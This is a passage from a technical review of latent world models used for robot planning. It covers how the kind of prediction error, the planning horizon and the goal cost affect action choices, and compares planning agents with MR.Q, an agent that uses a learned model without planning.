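The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero. The term ‖ē‖² is the shared error, a shift common to all the candidates. The other term is the action-specific error, which distorts the differences between candidates. For the costs in the opening example, the same arithmetic splits B's error of 0.41 into 0.11 shared and 0.30 action-specific, while all of A's error is shared.

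In a latent space, however, a shared shift doesn't always add the same amount to every cost. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), cost is squared distance to the goal, and two candidates actually end at (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their true costs are 1 and 4. Shifting both predictions by (0, 10) makes the costs 101 and 104, which preserves their order. Shifting both by (−3, 0) makes the costs 4 and 1, which reverses the order even though this shift is much smaller. A shared error ē changes the cost gap between candidates i and j by 2ē·(pᵢ − pⱼ). The effect depends on the error's direction as well as its size, so experiments are needed to determine whether it harms decisions.

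### Correcting one part at a time

Min and colleagues tested four families of models: DINO-WM, DreamerV3, PLDM (which plans with learned latent dynamics) and PreJEPA (which puts a transformer on top of frozen DINOv2 features). The tasks were PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube. They used 256 starting states per task and, for each state, 300 candidate action sequences from the last round of a cross-entropy search with LeWorldModel. They ran every candidate in the simulator from an identical copy of its starting state to find its actual outcome.

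They then repaired the predictions in two ways, both of which require knowing the real outcomes. One repair removed only the shared error, and the other only the action-specific error. After each repair, they checked how closely ranking the candidates by goal cost matched ranking them by physical error, such as the block's distance and angle from the goal. They also measured the average physical error of the 30 candidates with the lowest goal costs, which the cross-entropy method would keep.

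Shared error made up the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, removing the action-specific error gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than removing the shared error, even though it left more prediction error. Removing the shared error did not give clearly better results on either measure in any combination.

The most striking case is DINO-WM on Reacher, where 92% of the squared error was shared in an earlier sample of 64 starts. Removing all of the shared error left the rank correlation unchanged at about 0.63, while removing the other 8% raised it to 0.84. The larger sample confirmed that the unshared error mattered more.

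Removing the shared error takes one correction per start, while removing the action-specific error takes 300, so comparing the two repairs doesn't show which would be easier to learn. The relative size of the two errors also depends on which plans are compared. By its last round, a search has narrowed to similar plans, whose predictions are likely to be wrong in similar ways. When Min and colleagues compared four more varied action sequences per start, action-specific error was larger than shared error in 15 of 16 combinations.

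The result was different for LeWorldModel, which was not among the four families. In that experiment, the researchers executed the average of the 30 selected plans, as the cross-entropy method does. On PushT and Reacher, removing the shared error gave better results than removing the action-specific error. Several things differed between the two experiments, and Min and colleagues could not tell which one was responsible. The results therefore do not establish that shared error is always harmless.

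As a control, they also trained LeWorldModel without the loss term that prevents its encoder from collapsing. The encoder collapsed and prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task.

| Task | Success, healthy model | Success, collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 56% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these rates come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the drops are too large to be noise. A supporter of the accuracy view could fairly object that the collapsed model accurately predicts only its own nearly constant code, not the world. The control is therefore good evidence against ranking models by latent error, but weaker evidence against judging them by physical accuracy.

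### The decision-relevant residual

Separating out the shared error still leaves some harmless error behind. If a model predicts costs of 10, 20 and 30 where the true costs are 1, 2 and 3, its errors differ between candidates but its ranking is perfect. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, define a measure that ignores this kind of error too. Let ĉₖ be the predicted cost of candidate k and cₖ the cost computed from its real outcome. Multiplying all the predicted costs by a positive number a and adding a constant b never changes which is lowest. The decision-relevant residual (DRR) is the largest error that remains after the best such adjustment:

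DRR = min over a > 0 and b of maxₖ |aĉₖ + b − cₖ|.

It limits how bad the planner's choice can be. Let j be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, k* the one with the lowest true cost, and uₖ = aĉₖ + b − cₖ the remaining error. Since ĉⱼ ≤ ĉₖ*,

cⱼ = aĉⱼ + b − uⱼ ≤ aĉₖ* + b − uⱼ = cₖ* + uₖ* − uⱼ ≤ cₖ* + 2 DRR.

Model A has a DRR of zero, because subtracting 5 from its costs makes them exact. The best adjustment of model B turns its costs into about 1.59, 1.41 and 2.41, for a DRR of 0.59. By the bound, the action chosen using B can have a true cost at most 1.18 above the lowest available, and the actual difference is 1. The bound also guarantees that the planner chooses correctly if the best candidate's true cost is lower than the runner-up's by more than twice the DRR.

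The bound concerns the latent goal cost, so a low DRR won't help if that cost is a poor guide to physical progress. To test whether a low DRR does help, Lu and colleagues took six pairings of a trained LeWorldModel or DINO-WM model with a task and trained each for another 1,500 updates with each of three recipes, which gave 18 configurations. They froze the planner's final candidates, ran 128 of them from each state in the simulator, and used the models from before and after the extra training to select from the same set. Using the same set matters because changing the model normally changes the search too, so a better result may not come from better ranking of the candidates.

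The extra training lowered prediction error in all 18 configurations, by up to 30%, but its effect on choices varied much more. Lu and colleagues measured how much of the gap the training closed between the original model's choices and choices made with the real outcomes. On the development states, training cut prediction error by 23% for both DINO-WM on PushT and LeWorldModel on Cube, but it cut DRR by 19% for DINO-WM and only 3% for LeWorldModel. On separate test states, it closed 57% of the gap for DINO-WM and 8% for LeWorldModel, which was not distinguishable from zero.

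Across all 18 configurations, the reduction in DRR had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for squared prediction error. Removing only the shared part of the cost error gave a correlation of 0.08, because the remaining error still includes harmless rescaling. Lu and colleagues measured the DRR here in an average form, √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true costs within a state.

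The advantage of the DRR over squared error is plausible but not firmly established. The 18 configurations come from only six starting models, so they are not independent. Lu and colleagues had preregistered a simpler measure instead, the change in how often the model orders two candidates correctly, which reached 0.73. Squared error, with a correlation of 0.61, was also still quite informative about decisions. The DRR takes more work to compute than squared error, since someone has to execute every candidate.

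### What true futures would fix

The same experiments contain some of the best evidence for the accuracy view. For each wrong choice, Lu and colleagues checked whether the planner would have chosen well if it had known the real outcomes and used the same goal cost. If so, they counted a prediction failure, and if not, an objective failure. Prediction failures occurred in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, and objective failures in 0% to 20%. Prediction failures were more common for every pairing of model and task, so better predictions would have prevented most of the wrong choices.

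On PushT, continuing to train on recorded data with the usual prediction loss reduced prediction failures from 61% to 46% of choices with LeWorldModel and from 49% to 20% with DINO-WM. This training used no information about the planner or the goal.

Min and colleagues made a similar comparison for LeWorldModel, ranking the same 300 candidates with predicted outcomes and then with encoded real ones. Using the real outcomes raised the rank correlation with physical error from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher, from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT and from 0.06 to 0.30 on TwoRoom. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero.

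The Cube results seem to conflict, since Lu and colleagues found more prediction failures than objective failures there too. But they looked only at the best candidate, while Min and colleagues looked at the order of the whole pool and at its top 30. An excellent plan might have the lowest goal cost even if that cost ranks the other plans poorly.

Supporters of either view can accept these numbers. A perfect model has no action-specific error and a DRR of zero, so it ranks candidates as well as the goal cost allows. The comparison with true futures measures how much planning could gain from better prediction. It doesn't show whether the next 20% reduction in average error will bring any of that gain. On Cube, a reduction of that size brought almost none.

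### Models trained for one reward

Like the model that ignores the block's orientation, a value-equivalent model may have discarded information that a new user's goal depends on. The model that always predicts state Z can't help a user who wants the block in Y, and more training on the old reward wouldn't change that.

The obvious remedy is to include more value functions in training. But Grimm and colleagues' counting result suggests that each independent function removes some of the model's freedom to differ from the true one, and that freedom was the appeal of value equivalence. An agent that must pursue any goal picture a user supplies needs a large set of value functions, so its model may end up close to the true one, and people holding either view would then choose nearly the same model.

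Specialised models don't always transfer badly. When Eysenbach and colleagues reused their optimistic gridworld model on other goals, it didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks and sometimes sped it up on similar ones. But the experiment used one small grid, so it is weak evidence about how such a model would transfer on a robot with cameras.

The objection applies mainly to training. Researchers can train a model for general accuracy and still judge it by how it ranks candidate actions for many different goals. Min and colleagues and Lu and colleagues mostly use ranking in this way.

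### Whether decision-aware training improves control

Results with value-aware losses are mixed, but Wei and colleagues' survey suggests that decision-aware training is most useful when a model can't learn everything. The loss in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* penalises an error more if the value changes steeply in that direction. With a large enough network, it led to much the same solutions as maximum likelihood on two simulated robots. It did better than maximum likelihood when the network had fewer layers or when the researchers added irrelevant variables to the state. A related method trains the model to predict policy gradients, the directions in which the policy should change. With irrelevant variables, it had a clear advantage in a simple linear control problem, but not on simulated robots.

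Min and colleagues ran a controlled comparison for planners that use a goal image. They froze LeWorldModel's encoder and trained its predictor further with six objectives on four tasks, with three random seeds each, for 72 training runs in total. One objective was plain squared error, and the other five added terms meant to improve how the model predicts the differences between actions. All six used the same number of updates and the same data, which included 2,000 starts per task with four different action sequences from each.

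Squared error has a weakness that these objectives try to address. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true action-specific differences, and g the ratio of their sizes. The action-specific error, as a fraction of the true differences, is then

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc = (1 − c²) + (g − c)².

If the direction is only half right (c = 0.5), predicting differences of the correct size gives Q = 1, the same score as predicting no differences between actions. Halving the predicted differences lowers Q to 0.75 without improving their direction. Similarly, on PushT, training on squared error shrank the predicted differences from 71% to 25% of their true size in rollouts of 100 environment steps, with no clear change in direction.

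Some of the new objectives improved the predicted differences. Min and colleagues then tested plain squared error and two of the new objectives in closed loop, on 256 episodes per task. One of the two, "transition", adds a term for the true change from one step to the next, and the other, "branch", adds a term for the geometry of the outcomes of different actions.

| Task | Before further training | Squared error | Transition | Branch |
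|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 89.1% | 82.4% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| TwoRoom | 85.9% | 86.2% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Reacher | 59.0% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 59.5% |
| Cube | 63.7% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 64.6% |

Neither alternative differed detectably from squared error on any task. On Reacher, the transition objective reduced action-specific error by 8%, but success was 2.3 points lower, with an interval from 8.1 points lower to 3.5 points higher. The only clear change was on PushT, where further training with plain squared error lowered success by 6.6 points.

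These intervals do not rule out gains of a few points. In a preregistered follow-up on 2,048 new PushT starts, objectives that kept the predicted differences from shrinking led to slightly better choices among four candidates over long rollouts, but the interval for the improvement just included zero.

Lu and colleagues found similarly small effects from further training in closed loop. It raised success in 9 of the 13 configurations they tested, but mostly by amounts within the noise. Combining the scores of several models gave a clearer gain on PushT. Success was already near its ceiling on most of their tasks, so better choices of action could not raise it much.

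Each of the 72 runs also lasted only 500 updates and used a frozen encoder, so training could not change what the latent state contains. A decision-aware objective might achieve more if it could shape the latent state from the start, as reward and value prediction do in TD-MPC2.

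## The view that the horizon and the goal measure set the limit

Suppose a planner predicts five steps ahead and compares the result with a picture of a goal that is twenty steps away. Every plan it considers will end well short of the goal. If they all end about equally far from it, or if the right plan ends farther away than a wrong one, the planner will choose badly even if its predictions are exact. On this view, many failures of MPC come from the planning horizon and the goal measure, so a better predictor would not fix them.

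The planning horizon K is the number of steps the planner simulates, and the target distance L is the number of steps a competent agent would take to reach the target. With K = 5 and L = 20, the planner scores five predicted states against a target that is too far away to reach in five steps.

### How far ahead a model can rank actions

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how large L can become before a model stops giving useful guidance. They trained a predictor with 3.75 million parameters on top of each of five frozen image and video encoders: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. The training data came from thirteen Meta-World tasks, and they tested on those thirteen and three more. One step in their work is two consecutive robot actions.

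Alrasheed and colleagues' ranking test starts from a point in a successful expert demonstration. The model rolls out the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives. The test scores each sequence by how close its nearest predicted state comes to what the expert observed L steps later. It measures closeness by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two latent vectors. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's, so 0 is perfect and 50 is chance. They call a ranking reliable if the average percentile is at most 10.

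In five-step rollouts on four door and drawer tasks, the ranking was reliable for targets up to ten steps away with V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and up to five steps away with the other three encoders. Expert demonstrations of the sixteen tasks took 16 to 53 steps. On recordings of a real robot, the ranking was not reliable for targets any farther away, although steps in the two datasets are not directly comparable.

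A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't extend the range. Training V-JEPA 2.1's predictor on five-step rollouts instead of single steps raised the range from five to ten, but training on rollouts of up to twenty steps added nothing more. Imagining more steps at planning time did help, as these expert percentiles for V-JEPA 2.1 show:

| Steps imagined | Target 5 steps away | 10 steps away | 20 steps away |
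|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On one task, the best random sequence scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% below when it was twenty steps away. This suggests that five steps of movement barely change the score when the target is distant, so the planner has almost no basis for choosing one sequence over another.

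However, random actions are easy to beat. When the alternatives were noisy copies of the expert's actions, the percentile for twenty-step rollouts and targets rose from 0 to 12 with moderate noise and to 25 with slight noise. A model that can distinguish purposeful movement from random movement may still be unable to pick the better of two sensible plans.

### The same planner with a perfect predictor

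Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator to find out how much of the problem was prediction error. They ran each candidate action sequence from a saved copy of the current state, recorded the outcome and restored the saved state. They scored candidates by the true distance of the hand, gripper and object from the target state, so the scores didn't depend on the encoder either. The planner simulated five steps, executed one and replanned. The target was always a state a fixed number of steps ahead in an expert's run of the same episode.

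The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. Nothing else changed, and there was no prediction error in either condition, so the greater target distance must have caused the drop.

The learned model with V-JEPA 2.1 reached 76% and 40% in the same two conditions. Perfect prediction therefore added about 16 percentage points for near targets and almost nothing for distant ones. This comparison is rougher because the learned model used cosine distance between latent states and the simulator used physical distance.

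Alrasheed and colleagues then compared several remedies with the learned model. They ran twenty episodes of each of the sixteen tasks, with these results:

| Target | Steps imagined | Candidates per round | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the finished task | 5 | 100 | No | 23% |
| Picture of the finished task | 5 | 100 | Yes | 30% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | 100 | No | 36% |
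| Picture of the finished task | 30 | 17 | Yes | 47% |
| Picture of the finished task | 30 | 100 | Yes | 52% |
| Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 | 100 | Yes | 76% |

Replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%, because the target was still out of reach of a five-step rollout. Rolling out 17 candidates for 30 steps raised success to 47% and took about as much computation as rolling out 100 candidates for 5 steps. Nearby subgoals from an expert helped most, but the planner still needed a trained world model. In an earlier test on four tasks with the same kind of subgoals, an untrained predictor succeeded in 0.8% of episodes, compared with 76% for trained ones.

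A longer rollout helps less when the goal picture doesn't quite match the scene. The goal pictures in the table came from an expert's run of the same episode, so every object was in exactly the right place. With a picture from a different run, where objects could be elsewhere, a 30-step rollout raised success only from 25% to 32%, and results got worse on five of the sixteen tasks.

### When progress needs a detour

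The block-pushing robot shows how a goal cost can mislead a planner even when its model is perfect. Suppose a square block, 6 cm wide, sits 10 cm to the right of its outline. The robot has to push it left, but the pusher is touching the block's left side. In the goal picture, the block is on the outline and the pusher is touching its right side. Suppose also that the goal cost is the block's distance from its place in the picture plus the pusher's distance from its own place, and that the pusher moves 1 cm per step.

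At the start, the block is 10 cm from its place and the pusher is 4 cm from its own, for a cost of 14. The correct plan takes the pusher around the block, 3 cm up, 6 cm right and 3 cm down, and then pushes left for 10 cm:

| Steps taken | Position | Goal cost | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left of the block | 14 | 22 |
| 5 | Passing above the block | 16.7 | 17 |
| 12 | Right of the block | 20 | 10 |
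| 17 | Halfway through the push | 10 | 5 |
| 22 | Finished | 0 | 0 |

The planner can also choose a useless plan, in which the pusher slides 4 cm left, away from the block, to its position in the goal picture. This lowers the goal measure to 10, and a planner that imagines five steps will prefer that to 16.7. Replanning doesn't help, because once the pusher is there, every other five-step plan looks worse than staying put. From the original position, the planner would have to imagine at least 18 steps for the detour to give a lower measure than the useless plan.

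Alrasheed and colleagues had a similar result in a drawer-closing task. With five-step rollouts and a target twenty steps away, about 75% of random sequences scored better than the expert's, but none did with twenty-step rollouts.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports the same problem on a real robot. A Franka arm had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, given only a picture of the result. To fetch the object, the arm first had to move away from its final position. A planner using V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input, never succeeded at this. It completed two of seven drawer tasks, which needed only a straight push or pull.

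### What the goal cost missed in TwoRoom

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examines a similar failure in a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. The planner simulated 25 steps ahead in both cases, but it reached 94% of goals that lay 25 steps later in a recording and only 26% of those 100 steps later.

After 75 rollout steps, the predictor's error was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, so the predictor was not the problem. The latent state also contained what the planner needed, since a linear fit recovered the dot's position from it almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

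The fault was in the goal measure, the squared distance between latent states. Singh encoded images of the dot at many positions and compared latent distance with true distance. Latent distance rose over short separations, levelled off at about 80 units and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal could therefore reduce the latent distance by moving farther away. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot ended up farther from the goal than it had started.

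Singh then changed only the measure of distance to the goal. Using the distance between positions decoded from the latent states raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded images raised it to 98%, even though the network predicted physical distance less accurately than the decoded positions did. For pairs of points equally far apart, the network's estimates were on average 24% higher when the wall stood between the points. The distance between decoded positions does not account for the wall, and the original measure was 4% lower for points on opposite sides of it.

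These results show that a rollout doesn't have to reach the goal if the cost measures progress towards it. But the goals were closer than "100 steps" suggests, because the recorded dot had wandered. With the repaired cost, the planner typically reached the goal in 24 to 49 steps, which is one or two rollouts. Singh also tested only one environment, with 50 episodes per condition.

### Why accurate prediction doesn't fix the distances

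Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, proved that perfect prediction does not determine distances in latent space. Suppose the current state is at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional latent space and two goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first goal is closer. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 in the encoder's outputs and in the predictor's inputs and outputs keeps every prediction exactly right, but the goals are now 3 and 2 away, so the second is closer. In general, for any invertible matrix A, replacing the encoder E(s) and predictor h(z, a) with AE(s) and Ah(A⁻¹z, a) gives an equally accurate model.

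LeWorldModel's Gaussian loss term discourages this kind of stretching, yet its latent distances still failed in TwoRoom. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model's latent states lie on a curved surface. A straight line through the latent space can cut across the curve, so two states can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. For one goal in TwoRoom, the rank correlation between latent distance and shortest-path distance was 0.91 for nearby positions but −0.17 over the whole arena.

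They replaced the original goal measure with distance along the surface formed by the latent states. To estimate this distance, they encoded a sample of training images, linked latent states that were among each other's 15 nearest neighbours, and measured the shortest path through the links. This required no new training. Success on the most distant goals rose from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom, from 81% to 100% in Reacher, from 35% to 51% in Cube and from 13% to 28% in PushT. Using four times as many candidates with the original measure raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points.

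### Learned costs

Other methods train a network to supply a better cost. In *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), a learned score estimates whether the goal is reachable in the remaining steps, and a high score lowers a plan's cost. If the score can halve the cost, a plan that can reach the goal in time may be chosen over one that can't, even if it ends almost twice as far from the goal. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) instead fits a linear model of the dynamics and measures distance only in the part of the latent space which that model identifies, leaving out content irrelevant to planning.

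Sommer and Schilling trained a value function to estimate the number of steps to any goal. On TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, it raised the cross-entropy method's success with LeWorldModel from 13% to 73%, but success with PLDM fell from 52% to 49%. A network trained to revise plans reached 94% with the same PLDM model and value function, so the search was probably limiting success in that case. On Reacher, the learned value function lowered the cross-entropy method's success with LeWorldModel from 99% to 88%. Latent distance was already a good guide there, and the learned value function added errors.

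Singh also found that, on the weights Maes and colleagues had released, the learned cost raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 14% to only 34%, while decoded positions raised it to 70%. A cost trained on encoded images must score predicted latent states during planning, and this model's predictions drifted away from real encodings. The cost's error was 74% larger on predicted states than on real ones. Training on both reduced the gap to 11%, and the 34% result already includes that fix. A learned cost can therefore depend on the predictor's accuracy.

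Alrasheed and colleagues also tried learned goal scores, trained on demonstrations, and found that cosine distance did at least as well in closed loop.

### Value functions after a short rollout

When the task has rewards, a value function can stand in for a longer rollout, as it does in TD-MPC2. *MODIP* (2026), a method for improving robot policies, uses the same kind of score for a plan of H steps:

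Σ γᵏ r̂ₖ + γᴴ V(ẑ_H), with k running from 0 to H − 1,

where r̂ₖ is the predicted reward at step k and V(ẑ_H) is the estimated value of the last predicted state. In the block example, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the block reaches its outline. Neither five-step plan earns anything during the rollout. After five steps of the detour, the robot needs 17 more, so with γ = 0.99 its state is worth 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84. The useless plan leaves it 26 steps from success, worth 0.77. An accurate value function would therefore choose the detour with only a five-step rollout.

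TD-MPC2 depends heavily on its value function. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with its latent dynamics alone, horizons of up to ten steps gave nearly random results on CartPole and Pendulum. Even the versions trained on state variables needed 20 to 50 steps, instead of the usual three, to match the full agent's performance.

In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot arm using vision and touch succeeded in six of ten maze trials with a value function at the end of each rollout and in two of ten without it. This result fits the pattern, but with so few trials the difference could be chance.

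A value function moves the difficulty of looking far ahead from planning to training. It has to be learned from experience of the task, or of many goals if users will choose the goal later.

### Generating subgoals

The expert subgoals in Alrasheed and colleagues' best result came from a successful run of the same episode the robot was about to attempt, so a robot that had such a run could copy it. Alrasheed and colleagues describe obtaining subgoals without an expert as an open problem, and several groups have worked on it.

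*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses a second world model to make subgoals. This model predicts the result of a macro-action, which is a few numbers that encode a whole stretch of movement. A high-level planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first predicted state becomes the target for an ordinary short-horizon planner. Both planners replan as the robot moves. In the block example, two macro-actions of 11 steps each would cover the whole detour, so the goal measure would be applied only where it is informative.

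This method raised the Franka arm's success from 0% to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box. On PushT, using DINO-WM, it raised success only from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away, but from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. Enlarging the ordinary model didn't match these gains. In *H-JEPA*, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) trained three levels together, each with its own latent space. Success in Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze, rose from 18% to 73%, and planning took less computation.

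High-level search can be slow. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) replaces it with a small network that guides the high-level model directly. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) generates subgoals with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible future states. Its planner still has to search over the noise, so it is slower than a planner that uses a deterministic model.

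*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict subgoals from demonstrations that don't record the demonstrator's actions. The network learns where a task usually goes next, and a frozen world model is used to plan how to get there. In a simulated building, a four-legged robot had to walk to a named object. It succeeded in 82% or 91% of trials, depending on the type of subgoal network, compared with 5% when planning directly towards a goal picture and 29% with subgoals found by high-level search. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten kitchen tasks, Masip and colleagues report 89% success against 4% for direct planning, though the two methods started from different states.

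Those subgoals still came from demonstrations of the same tasks. Masip and colleagues used a fixed set of instructions and didn't test new ones. Subgoals found by search avoid this limit, but they depend on a high-level model that predicts accurately over long stretches, so prediction error still matters on a longer timescale.

### What better prediction adds once the cost is right

Lu and colleagues' finding that prediction errors explained most wrong choices is compatible with this view, because they compared candidates from a finished search. If the goal measure had steered the search away from a detour, the detour would not have been among those candidates. Their result shows that better predictions would help the planner choose among the candidates it had found, but the goal measure may still have kept it from finding a better one.

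You and colleagues tested both factors together. They ran the planner with the learned predictor and with the simulator, using either the usual latent distance or their graph distance. The success rates below come from 100 pairs of starts and goals in each condition:

| Task and goal distance | Latent distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, simulator | Graph distance, learned predictor | Graph distance, simulator |
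|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT, 50 steps | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT, 100 steps | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, perfect prediction did not help when the planner used the usual goal cost. On Cube, it added 7 points with the usual cost and 24 with the better one. A poor goal cost can hide the benefit of a better predictor, so an experiment that improves only the predictor may underestimate how much prediction matters.

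Sommer and Schilling found that on Cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that a grasp would lift the cube when the gripper had missed it, an error that no search method or cost function could correct. Retraining the world model on the robot's own attempts, and then retraining the planner, raised the success rate from 93% to 95% with LeWorldModel and from 85% to 93% with PLDM.

Longer rollouts can also make better prediction more useful. On eight Meta-World tasks with targets twenty steps away, Alrasheed and colleagues extended the rollout from five steps to twenty. The success rate rose from 17% to 37% with their learned model and from 4% to 55% with the simulator, which predicts perfectly. The learned model did better at five steps, presumably because its latent distance was a better guide than the simulator's physical distance. Accurate prediction seems to have mattered more at twenty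 steps, although the different distance measures make the size of the advantage uncertain.

Even the simulator failed in 45% of those episodes, and it failed in 64% of the most distant PushT trials that You and colleagues ran with the graph distance. They suspect that contact is part of the reason. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, so the two latent states may be neighbours in the graph. The robot can lift the cube from only one of those states.

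## The view that learning to predict helps more than planning

An agent can benefit from learning a model even if it never uses the model to plan. When the block-pushing robot is rewarded only for reaching the outline, most of its pushes get no reward, so it learns little from rewards alone. If it also predicts the result of each push, it has an error to learn from at every step. To reduce that error, its encoder has to represent the block's position and orientation and the pusher's position, which a policy also needs. On this view, a world model is useful mainly for the latent states it produces, and a policy that uses them can act well without planning.

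### How MR.Q works

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, put this idea into practice with an agent called MR.Q, short for Model-based Representations for Q-learning. It learns a model but never plans with it:

1. One encoder turns each observation into a latent state, and another combines that latent state with an action.
2. From the combined vector, a linear layer predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends.
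3. Training runs these predictions over a short recorded sequence, feeding each predicted latent state into the next step. It adjusts the encoders and the linear layer to reduce the prediction errors.
4. Two separate networks learn to act. The critic estimates the value of an action from the combined vector, and the actor chooses an action from the latent state. Their errors don't change the encoders.
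5. To act, the agent encodes the observation and runs the actor once.

For each predicted step, the loss is

λ_R · (reward loss) + λ_D · ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ_T · (d̂ − d)²,

where ẑ and z are the predicted and actual next latent states, d is 1 if the episode ends and 0 otherwise, and the λs are fixed weights. An older copy of the encoder supplies z, which makes collapse less likely. The actor and critic closely follow TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method that has no world model. TD3 trains two critics and learns from the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

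Better prediction should still lead to better choices in such an agent, but through more accurate values instead of search. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this for a simplified version, in which the value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the combined vector. Learning the weights from experience then gives the same values as rolling out a linear model. The error in those values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the model's largest prediction error. That prediction error is the error in the reward plus the error in the next vector, with the vector's error multiplied by the largest weight. The bound doesn't apply to MR.Q, whose critic is nonlinear and performs much better than a linear one.

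Fujimoto and colleagues measured how much prediction contributes by removing the prediction losses and training the encoders on the critic's errors instead. Scores fell on all four benchmarks. The drop was 0.56 on Gym locomotion tasks, where 1 is TD3's score, and 0.78 on Atari games, where 1 is human performance. On DeepMind Control, a set of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of 1, the drop was 0.19 with state variables and only 0.07 with images. Neither version plans, so this is good evidence that prediction can help without planning.

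The full agent used the same settings in all 118 environments. It had the best average score on DeepMind Control with both kinds of input, but DreamerV3, whose model is 40 times as large, beat it on Atari.

### Adding prediction to PPO

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with PPO, a widely used method that normally learns without a world model. They trained it with and without predictive features, at four network sizes, to control two simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a plane, and Humanoid is a more complex body that moves in three dimensions.

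Without prediction, making the network larger helped little or not at all. Some larger networks did worse than smaller ones on HalfCheetah, and performance on Humanoid barely changed. With prediction, PPO did better at every size on both robots. This suggests that rewards alone did not give the larger networks enough to learn from. But PPO doesn't plan in either condition, so the experiment can't show whether planning would have helped.

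### MR.Q and Newt

Obando-Ceron and colleagues chose Newt as the planning agent for their comparison. Hansen, Su and Wang developed Newt from TD-MPC2 to learn 200 tasks at once from language instructions (*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, 2025). The tasks come from ten domains, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games.

With 10 million steps of experience, MR.Q matched or outperformed Newt in all ten domains, averaged over five training runs. It stayed ahead in runs of up to 50 million steps. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then gave both agents camera images through a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and MR.Q learned faster and finished higher in all five domains they tested.

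When one agent had to learn all 200 tasks together, MR.Q's advantage was mostly in speed. It led for much of training, but the two agents finished with similar scores. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also took agents trained on the 200 tasks for 10 million steps and fine-tuned them separately on each of 28 new tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

| Test | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 training tasks, after 2 million steps | 0.11 | 0.08 |
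| 28 new tasks, before fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 28 new tasks, after 100,000 steps | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 28 new tasks, after 200,000 steps | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 new tasks, so its lead was far from uniform.

It also needed less computing time to reach a given score in the five domains where Obando-Ceron and colleagues made this comparison. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a million steps of HalfCheetah took MR.Q 10 hours and TD-MPC2 45 hours on the same hardware.

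### Why the comparison doesn't isolate planning

Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that performance across many tasks depends mainly on representation learning rather than planning. But Newt also trains its encoder to predict future latent states and rewards, so predictive features alone can't explain why MR.Q did better. The result does show that an agent can match Newt without planning.

The two agents also differ in ways unrelated to planning. Newt trains its encoder partly on value errors, which MR.Q does not do. Newt's policy also learns partly by imitating recorded actions, and the agents train their critics with different losses. Any of these differences could affect the scores.

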